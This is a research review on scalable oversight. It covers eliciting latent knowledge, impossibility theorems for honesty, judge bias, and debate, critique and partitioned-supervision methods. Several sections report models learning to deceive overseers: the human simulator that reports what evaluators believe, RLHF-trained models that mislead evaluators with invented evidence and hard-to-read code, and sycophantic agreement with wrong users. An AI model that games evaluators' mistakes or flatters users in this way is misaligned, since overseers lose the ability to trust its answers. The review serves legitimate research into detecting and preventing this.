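*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the general problem with a vault that protects a diamond. An AI model predicts what the vault's camera will show after a given sequence of actions. People can't follow the more complicated sequences, and some of these would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the picture correctly then, the model needs information about the tampering. The problem is to train it to report that information.

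The obvious approach is to add a second output, called the reporter, that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Developers would train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. But two very different reporters would do well in this training:

- A direct translator reports what the model's own information implies, in terms that people understand.
- A human simulator reports what a person would believe after watching the video.

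The direct translator and the human simulator both answer "yes" when the diamond is plainly safe and "no" when a thief takes it in full view. If a thief leaves a convincing fake in its place, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

A judge trained on preference labels can likewise learn to choose either the answer that its own information favors or the answer that people would prefer. These are the same for the prism problem, because people can divide 96 by 16. They differ on the date question if people tend to treat 30 days as a month. For matters of taste, there may be no difference. If the better headline is simply the one people like more, an honest judge has to predict what people like.

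Christiano and colleagues point out that any mistake in the labels favors the human simulator, because it can reproduce the mistake. If people make no mistakes, the two reporters fit the labels equally well, and the result depends on which one is easier to learn.

The simulator could well be simpler than the translator. One illustration uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell, while people see only rough totals and think in terms of moving objects. A translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, but a simulator needs only the rules people expect objects to follow. As the objects get larger, the patterns grow faster than the rules, so the simulator can become the simpler one. The predictor may also contain a model of human behavior that the reporter can reuse. A language model trained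 on human writing probably contains a good one.

### An example with 1,000 comparisons

Suppose people label 1,000 comparisons and judge 900 of them correctly. In the other 100, the wrong answer sounds more confident, and people prefer it 80 times. A truthful judge matches

900 + 20 = 920 labels.

A second judge also chooses correctly on the 900 but predicts that people will prefer the confident answer on the 100. It matches

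900 + 80 = 980 labels.

Training favors the second judge, which is right only 90% of the time, over the truthful judge, which is always right. The second judge would also score higher on a test using new labels from the same people, by 98% to 92%.

If people make only 30 mistakes on the 100 hard comparisons, the truthful judge matches 970 labels and the judge that picks the confident answer matches 930. The two judges tie at 50 mistakes, so more careful annotators can reverse the result.

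But even 30 wrong labels out of 1,000 are harmful if the model can predict them. Suppose people miss the error only when the confident answer also contains a formula, and exactly 30 of the confident answers do. A judge that learned this rule would match all 1,000 labels, while a judge that always preferred the correct answer would match 970. Independent, random mistakes make the labels less informative, but they don't give a judge any such rule to learn.

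Whether a model's earlier training gives the truthful judge enough of a head start depends on how many more labels the other judge, which picks the confident answer, matches. For a learner that expects 10% of labels to be wrong at random, each label that only one judge matches shifts the odds toward that judge by a factor of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. If the confident-answer judge matches 60 more labels, the odds shift toward it by a factor of 9⁶⁰, or about 10⁵⁷, and no realistic head start could make up for that. If it matches only one more, the factor is 9, and a head start might decide the outcome. Neural networks don't calculate odds this way, but the example shows how quickly predictable mistakes add up.

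Christiano and colleagues also reason that if a model needs 10,000 examples to learn to report honestly, it can tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a dataset the size of Con-J's mathematics set could contain at most a handful of systematic mistakes. They still consider mistakes in the data the lesser problem, because developers can reduce them with more careful labeling, whereas even training on perfect labels might produce the human simulator.

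### How far does the impossibility proof go?

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn this argument into theorems. In their model, an agent answers a question about some fact Y, and an evaluator who may not be able to observe Y rewards the answer:

reward = 1 if the answer is the value of Y that the evaluator considers most likely, and 0 otherwise.

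An answer is truthful if it equals Y. It is honest if it is the value that the agent itself considers most likely. Friedl and colleagues prove that the two coincide for a sufficiently capable agent with enough information, so a developer might hope to get honesty by rewarding true answers. Two other theorems show why this can fail:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, then every agent that earns the highest possible reward under all conditions is dishonest. It gives the answers the evaluator believes.
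- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, then a training method with no preference between equally successful agents may produce the dishonest one.

Their example of the second case is a model that learns to classify code as correct or incorrect. An engineer labels all the training code correctly. Predicting whether the code works and predicting what the engineer would say give the same results until the code contains a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

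The paper's title suggests a stronger result than this second theorem provides. The theorem shows only that correct labels can't guarantee honesty, so they might still produce it. Real training methods do favor some equally successful models over others, such as simpler ones, and this might favor either the honest judge or the dishonest one. The first theorem is more worrying for preference labels because it makes dishonesty certain, but it applies only to agents that perform perfectly under every possible change in conditions, which no real judge does. Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and the model divide the world into the same concepts, which may make the problem look easier than it is.

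### What Con-J learned from biased data

Ye and colleagues' experiment with biased data resembles the situation in the second theorem, because the labels were correct but a wrong rule also fit them. They kept only mathematics pairs in which the preferred answer was correct and the other was wrong. Then they changed the style of some training answers in one of two ways.

For format bias, they made the preferred answer more conversational and the other more formal. For verbosity bias, they added the restatement described earlier to the preferred answer. They varied the share of biased training pairs from none to all, and tested the judges on unaltered pairs and on pairs with the bias reversed.

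When all the training pairs had verbosity bias, the version of Con-J without rationales relied heavily on length. On unaltered pairs where the correct answer wasn't the longer one, it did slightly worse than chance.

A misleading rule can influence a judge even when it fits the labels less well than the truth. If the preferred answer is longer in a third of the pairs because of verbosity bias, and length is irrelevant in the rest, choosing the longer answer matches about two-thirds of the labels, while choosing the correct answer matches all of them. Yet on pairs with the bias reversed, the version trained without rationales was significantly less accurate than the version trained with them once more than a third of the training data had verbosity bias, or more than a fifth had format bias. Style is probably easier to learn than how to check a solution.

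The preferred answer was always correct, so the experiment shows how Con-J handles a misleading pattern in correct labels, but not how it handles annotators who prefer the wrong answer.

### Prior knowledge resists good labels too

Ye and colleagues suggest that Con-J resists bias partly because of what the model learned before preference training. They compare its effect to a penalty for moving away from the original parameters, θ₀:

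total loss = loss on the labels + (λ / 2) × ‖θ − θ₀‖²,

where θ stands for the current parameters and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

A version with a single parameter shows how this works. Let θ be the judge's preference for longer answers, which starts at 0, and suppose the labels push it toward 1 with a loss of (k / 2) × (θ − 1)². The total loss is lowest at

θ = k / (k + λ).

If k and λ are equal, θ ends at 0.5, so the judge picks up only half of the bias in the labels.

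But the formula is the same whether the labels are right or wrong. Suppose θ is instead the weight a judge gives to a new medical guideline that reverses older advice. Doctors who know the guideline label the answers correctly, and the penalty still makes the judge learn only half of the correction. Collecting more labels doesn't solve the problem, because if k rises to nine times λ, θ rises to 0.9 whether the labels contain a correction or a bias.

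Ye and colleagues assume that the original parameters are closer to an ideal judge's than random parameters would be. This assumption is reasonable for school arithmetic, but less so for recent discoveries, popular misconceptions or unusual tastes. Wen and colleagues showed in their work on training without human labels that a model can't know in advance that a particular user likes poems about the sun. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that resistance to labels could become a problem when people want a model to adopt fundamentally different values, and leave this to future work.

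A model's prior knowledge helps most when the mistakes in the labels are scattered. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) relates this to neural networks' tendency to learn simple rules first. If a model already has a clear idea of correctness, "choose the correct answer" is a simpler account of the labels than the same rule with hundreds of unrelated exceptions. The paper cites the weak-to-strong experiments by Burns and colleagues, in which the strong model recovered more of the truth if it had first trained on related material without labels. Systematic mistakes are harder to resist, because one simple rule, such as agreeing with the user, can account for many of them.

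### Training a policy to be convincing

A judge that has learned people's mistakes passes them on to any policy that trains against it. The refusals in the experiment by Liu and colleagues fooled only AI judges, and people would have seen through them. An earlier paper with the same first author as the work on training without human labels found that preference training can also produce answers that fool people. This was Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

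The experiments used two tasks with known correct answers and trained models with seven billion parameters. In the reading task, the model received a long passage and a question with two possible answers, chose one, and argued for it. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem.

The researchers trained two policies for reading. One used a reward model trained on people's assessments of similar arguments. The other used a reward model trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. For programming, the researchers didn't have enough human assessments, so they imitated how their evaluators worked. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so a program earned a reward if it passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This reward correlated more strongly with people's assessments (0.59)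 than actual correctness did (0.49).

People then assessed each model's answers to 250 questions per task, from before and after this training, without knowing which version had written them. The 35 freelancers who assessed reading answers had three minutes per question. The ten students who assessed programs had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct decisions.

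| | Reading, reward from similar assessments | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | Up 18.3 points |

The models' correctness barely changed. In programming, people's approvals and errors rose by almost the same amount, so nearly all the additional approvals must have been of wrong programs. In the first reading experiment, errors rose by much more than approvals, so people also rejected more correct answers. They were wrong 58.5% of the time on a choice between two answers, more often than if they had guessed.

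The evaluators' comments help explain why. After training, the reading models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with arguments that were consistent but untrue. The programming model's code was harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. Some of its wrong programs passed all the tests the evaluators wrote.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading answers from the model's internal activity. The probe they used did no better than chance, although it had been almost perfect at detecting flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them.

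These results come from small, old models and evaluators with little time. People without a time limit had established the correct answers to the reading questions, so more time would probably have prevented some of the mistakes. But a shortage of time can't be the whole explanation, because the assessments used to train the first reward model came from people without a time limit, and the policy trained with that reward model caused the largest rise in errors.

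It isn't clear whether a judge like Con-J would produce the same effect, because Wen and colleagues didn't use generative judges. A judge that checks evidence before choosing might catch an invented quotation and reject the answer containing it. But if people's labels favored that answer, Con-J's method would count that judgment as negative.

### Flattery

Flattery, which researchers usually call sycophancy, includes agreeing with a false claim because the user believes it. If people reward agreement, a model can learn to agree even when it could easily find the right answer. Harris and colleagues studied this with one-digit addition. A simulated user proposed an answer to a sum, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to say whether the answer was correct. Its reward depended on s, the evaluator's suggestibility, which varied between 0.5 and 1.5 in training:

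| | Model says "correct" | Model says "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| User is right | 1 or s, whichever is larger | 0 |
| User is wrong | s | 1 |

When the user is wrong, flattery gets a higher reward than honesty if s is above 1. If all values of s are equally likely, the average is exactly 1, so a model that always agrees with the user gets the same average reward as one that always tells the truth. (This leaves out some technical adjustments to the reward.) As with the direct translator and the human simulator, the reward alone can't distinguish these two models.

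In this case, training barely changed the model. It wrongly agreed with the user 47.4% of the time before training and 47.9% afterwards. Its accuracy after training was 51.5%, so wrong agreement seems to account for nearly all its mistakes. A language model's earlier training doesn't always favor honesty, even on sums it can presumably do.

Harris and colleagues then stated the evaluator's suggestibility in each training prompt, so the model could learn that some evaluators reward agreement and others reward accuracy. When the test prompt gave a suggestibility of 0%, lower than any value in training, wrong agreement fell to 21.6% and accuracy rose to 73.8%. Random suggestibility values in the prompts didn't help, so the improvement must have come from the information itself. But the method was unreliable. The model learned to use the information in six of the nine training runs and kept flattering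 the user in the other three.

In another test of the idea, on political articles, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model gave even-handed answers 82.0% of the time before training and 49.8% after training to imitate slanted articles. Stating each article's slant during training, then asking for unbiased writing, raised the rate to 64.8%, reversing a little less than half of the drop.

In both experiments the researchers knew exactly how the feedback was biased, because they had created the bias. A developer who knows that annotators reward agreement could describe this in the training prompts. But whoever labeled the date question presumably thought that July 12 was right, and a developer who also couldn't tell it was wrong would have no reason to describe that label as unreliable.

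## What helps when people can no longer tell which answer is better?

A short explanation would probably have corrected the annotators who preferred July 12. Counting back 12 days from August 12 gives July 31, and another 18 days gives July 13. The annotators could easily have checked this arithmetic, even though they missed the mistake. When people can't reliably compare two answers, a developer can look for a smaller question they can still answer. Critiques, debate and a method called partitioned supervision all do this. Evaluation-conditioned training instead accepts flawed labels and tries to train a model that does better than those labels.

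### Critiques written by a model

Judging whether a flaw that a model points out is real and important should be easier than finding the flaw yourself. OpenAI researchers tested this in 2022 in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. People who saw a model's critiques of a summary found about 50% more flaws in it than people who didn't. When the summaries had been written to mislead, people who saw critiques also found the intended flaws 50% more often.

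For every 10 flaws that unaided readers found, assisted readers reported about 15, but roughly 10 of those came directly from the model. The assisted readers added only about five of their own, perhaps because the model had already listed the obvious ones, or because they searched less hard. If they searched less hard, they would also be more likely to miss a flaw that the model left out. Finding more flaws also doesn't guarantee better choices. An early version of CriticGPT did not significantly help contractors choose between difficult programs.

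In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI system each judge whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. The system made 50 attempts at each sentence, each time splitting it into claims, searching the web, selecting quotations and giving a verdict. Its confidence was the share of usable attempts that gave the most common verdict.

The system was more accurate than people overall, but less accurate on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. It was right on 60.5% of those, while the majority vote of several people was right on 71.3%. The researchers therefore let people decide those sentences and the system decide the rest.

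| Who decided | Accuracy on all sentences |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI system | 87.7% |
| AI system, with people deciding when it was unsure | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the evidence it had found | 91.3% |

If the people in the last row rated the same 280 sentences, they must have been right on about 85% of them. They improved with help from a system that was less accurate on those sentences than unaided people were.

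Raters who saw the system's verdict, explanation and confidence relied on the system too much. Those who saw only search results and quotations did better when the system was right, and no worse when it was wrong. But as the raters gained practice, the search results and quotations stopped helping, and help that pushed them toward a verdict made them less accurate.

Jain and colleagues treated high-quality human ratings as the correct answers. Their results show that AI help can bring ordinary raters closer to careful ones, but they don't show what happens on questions that even careful raters get wrong.

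### Judging the judgments

People who can't compare two answers may still be able to compare two judgments of those answers. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* with 32 annotators, using multiple-choice questions in school mathematics and English that AI models answered better than the annotators did.

At the first level, an annotator saw two of a model's answers to a question and chose a final answer. At the second, they also saw two judgments in which the model had compared those answers. At the third, they also saw two of the model's assessments of the judgments.

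| Accuracy (%) | Mathematics, 7B model | Mathematics, 72B model | English, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own answers | 46.1 | 63.3 | 52.3 |
| People without help | 43.8 | 43.8 | 34.4 |
| People who saw two answers | 53.1 | 68.8 | 59.4 |
| People who also saw two judgments | 56.3 | 70.3 | 67.2 |
| People who also saw assessments of the judgments | 54.7 | 65.6 | 64.1 |

Most of the improvement came from seeing the model's answers. The judgments added a little, but the rise from 68.8% to 70.3% is only one question on a test of 64. Accuracy then fell at the third level in all three columns. When people judged other people's work on easier mathematics questions, accuracy rose at every level, from 66.3% for the original answers to 93.8% at the third. Wen and colleagues see their results as encouraging, but the tests with AI models give little reason to go beyond the second level.

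### Debate

In a debate, one model defends an answer, another model, the critic, can attack it, and a weaker judge decides. The judge has to check specific claims, such as whether a program fails on the input the critic gives, but doesn't have to solve the problem.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used other models as judges. Their procedure has four steps:

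1. A model called the proposer answers the problem.
2. A critic reads the answer and states whether it agrees.
3. Both argue for their positions in two rounds of speeches.
4. The judge decides whether the answer is correct, and this verdict can serve as a reward.

The critic can agree with the proposer, so nobody has to defend a position they think is false. For comparison, some judges saw only the answer, and others also read the proposer's defense of it but nothing from the critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers that a program could check.

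The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which penalizes a judge for favoring one verdict. If 74% of the answers are correct, a judge that approves everything is right 74% of the time. An F1 score combines how often a verdict is right with the share of relevant cases it catches. This judge's F1 is 85 out of 100 for correct answers but 0 for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1, the average of the two, is about 43.

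| Debaters and judge | Gain from debate over one-sided advice | Gain from one critique over the answer alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B (code) | +14.0 | +18.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | +14.0 | +17.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | +15.7 | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, judged by gpt-oss-20b (code) | +1.4 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B (code) | −0.2 | +2.3 |

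Debate clearly helped in the first three pairs and made no significant difference in the other two. Where it helped, judges approved fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many correct ones as before. That is useful for training because a policy rewarded for wrong answers will learn to produce more of them.

The speeches added almost nothing to the critic's opening statement. In the first pair, the judge scored 66.1 with the answer alone, 69.2 with one-sided advice, 84.6 with the critic's opening statement and 83.3 with the full debate. A developer could therefore skip the speeches and ask for a single independent critique.

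Elasky and colleagues found that pairs succeeded only when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones and the judge checked what the critic said. The gpt-oss judge worked through the problem itself in 82% of its correct verdicts after one-sided advice, but in only 31% after a debate. In the other cases, it mostly summarized what the debaters had said. These two conditions plausibly explain the results, but five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

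The size of the benefit also depends on the judge and its instructions. With simpler instructions, the first pair's gain over one-sided advice fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points. With the original instructions and a judge as large as the debaters, the gain was only 3.3 points. In both cases the judge was better at evaluating one-sided advice, so adding a critic helped less.

A critic could easily be better than people at spotting errors on the tasks where people need help. Making sure that people check its criticisms may be harder.

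### People who already trust the model

In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people knew that a model was usually but not always right. The questions were about law, medicine and Lojban (an invented language), and each had two possible answers.

In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, then discussed them with GPT-3.5 and could change their answers. The model's first answer was right on three of each person's four questions. People's accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by always accepting the model's first answer.

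Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both possible answers before the discussion. They ended at 73%, compared with 69% for the rest, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved. The arguments helped when the model's first answer was wrong, but people who hadn't seen them gave better-calibrated probabilities overall, since people tend to do better when they trust a model that is usually right.

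In the second experiment, people had more time and better sources. The 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions, researching each one online for about 20 minutes. They gave an initial probability, then read an answer by GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time. Half also received a list of points to look up, also written by GPT-4. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested points were likely to help.

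Online research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, including in a group that could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people took support for any one of the answer's claims as support for its conclusion. Ten people who researched the questions without AI help averaged 73%, and two of them did better than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. That group is too small to show that working alone is better, but the AI help evidently wasn't very useful here.

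The researchers also reexamined the study by Bowman and colleagues, in which participants had benefited from chatting with an unreliable model. On the study's factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Participants may have done well by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. This strategy would stop working once the model could correctly answer every question they could.

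When collecting preference labels, the obvious precaution is to hide the judge's verdict from annotators. Annotators who compare two answers from the same model don't automatically know which one it favors, but they learn this from a written judgment. Asking people to commit to a view first isn't enough, because participants in both of these experiments did that and still moved toward the model's answer. Showing only evidence, as in the fact-checking study, seems safer.

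### Ruling out one option at a time

Critiques and debate still need someone who can assess the whole question. A cardiologist may be unable to name a patient's disease but still be sure that it isn't a heart condition. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure a model's accuracy from judgments like this, which only rule out an answer.

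Suppose each case has four possible diagnoses, each from a different specialty. For each case, the developer asks one of the four specialists, chosen at random, whether the diagnosis in their field is correct. A "yes" identifies the correct diagnosis, while a "no" gives a complementary label, which rules out one of the four.

Write A for the model's accuracy, and q for the share of "no" cases in which the model avoids the option that the specialist ruled out. When the model is right, it always avoids that option. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of three wrong diagnoses, and the specialist was equally likely to rule out any of them. It therefore avoids the ruled-out option two-thirds of the time:

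q = A + (1 − A) × 2/3.

Solving for A gives

A = 3q − 2,

or, for K options,

A = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2).

If the model avoids the ruled-out diagnosis in 270 of 300 cases, q is 0.9, so we can estimate its accuracy as 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%, without knowing the correct diagnosis in any of those cases.

The estimate is less precise than one from full answers. Its standard error, which measures how far it typically lies from the true value, is

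√[(A + K − 2) × (1 − A) / n],

where n is the number of complementary labels. That is about 5.2 percentage points in this example, compared with 2.6 for 300 full answers. To match the precision of full answers, the developer would need about 3.9 times as many complementary labels. The "yes" cases can help. Out of 400 cases, about 100 would get a "yes" and 300 a "no", and the best weighted average of the two estimates has a standard error of about 3.4 points.

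The formula works only if every wrong option is equally likely to be the one ruled out. Yin and colleagues ensure this by choosing specialists at random, but a hospital would normally send a patient to the specialist who seems most relevant. Suppose a model is 70% accurate and this specialist always covers the wrong diagnosis the model picks when it errs. The model then avoids the ruled-out option only when it is right, so q is 0.7 and the estimate is 10%. If the specialist instead always covers a wrong diagnosis the model never picks, q is 1 and the estimate is 100%.

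The calculation also magnifies specialists' mistakes. An error of two percentage points in q becomes six points in A with four options, and 30 points with 16 options.

The researchers simulated the specialists using questions with known answers. On a medical exam, 300 complementary labels gave an average estimate of 92.67%, almost the same as the 92.66% from the full set of answers. The method did much worse when the task was to classify Japanese financial reports into 16 industries. Complementary labels alone gave an estimate of 10.8%, with a typical error of about 16 points, while full answers gave 19.4%.

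The researchers also used the labels to score candidate AI systems during an automated search for better designs, and the resulting systems did better than designs made by hand. A developer who only wants to know which of two systems is better can count how often each avoids the ruled-out options, because the formula doesn't change which one scores higher when the number of options is fixed.

Partitioned supervision doesn't help with an ordinary comparison of two answers. With K = 2, the formula becomes A = q, because someone who can rule out Answer 2 has already chosen Answer 1. The method needs at least three options and experts who can each rule one out. Yin and colleagues suggest also using it for software failures, since engineers can often tell that a bug didn't come from their own component, but essays and business plans rarely divide into such separate parts.

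### Describing better oversight than anyone can provide

In evaluation-conditioned training, each training prompt describes the evaluator, and the model is then asked for answers that would suit a better evaluator than any in training. People don't have to judge the hard cases, and only need to know something about how good their feedback was. Harris and colleagues tried this method on political articles and one-digit sums.

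The example of the diamond in the vault shows why this might bring out knowledge that no labeler checked. Suppose developers train the reporter on labels from people who saw footage from one camera, people who saw footage from three, and people who could also weigh the diamond, and tell it which evidence each person had. To predict all these labels, the model has to work out what each person could have noticed. The developers then ask it to predict the answer of someone who notices everything. If the model knows the diamond is a fake, a good simulation of that person would report it, just as a direct translator would.

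This depends on the model continuing the pattern correctly. It might interpret "someone who notices everything" as a very careful person with good cameras, and report what that person would believe. Both this interpretation and the intended one fit all the training labels, because none of them came from an ideal evaluator.

The two experiments by Harris and colleagues test different kinds of generalization. In the political one, the training articles ranged from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, so the "unbiased" writing they asked for lay between styles the model had seen. The improvement disappeared when the researchers attached the slant descriptions to the wrong articles, so the extra text alone didn't help. A Claude model graded the results and a related model wrote the training articles, which may have affected the scores.

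The addition experiment is closer to what supervising a stronger model would require, because the request lay outside the range of the training data. The method worked in six of the nine runs on one-digit sums and failed in the other three, which the average drop in flattery doesn't show. If wrong agreement stayed near 48% in the failed runs, it must have averaged about 8% in the successful ones.

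Neither experiment used human labels or a task that people can't check. A developer with human annotators could record how long they spent, what training they had and whether they ran the code. It is unknown whether a model could learn from such descriptions what a perfect evaluator would say.

### Better labels or better generalization?

Critiques and debate are meant to improve the labels people give. If an annotator checks a valid objection and changes their mind, training can use the corrected label like any other. These methods can help only as far as people can check the objections. Partitioned supervision combines specialists' partial answers into an estimate whose uncertainty a developer can calculate. It doesn't make each answer more informative, but the estimate itself doesn't rely on the model to generalize.

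Evaluation-conditioned training leaves the labels as they are and relies on the model to generalize beyond them. Weak-to-strong generalization does the same but doesn't tell the model how the labels might be flawed. This could work on tasks where people can't check even a single objection, where the other methods stop helping.

Researchers could also combine these approaches. Some annotators could choose without help, others could see evidence, and specialists could take as long as they needed. Training a model on labels from all three groups, with a description of how each group worked, would let it learn from real differences in oversight.

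Failures are much easier to notice in methods for improving labels than in evaluation-conditioned training. To test whether critiques help, a developer could plant errors in pairs of answers and see whether people with critiques choose better than people without them. For evaluation-conditioned training, a developer can hold back questions with known answers and check whether the model gets them right. But a model could pass that test by imitating a very careful person, who could also answer those questions.
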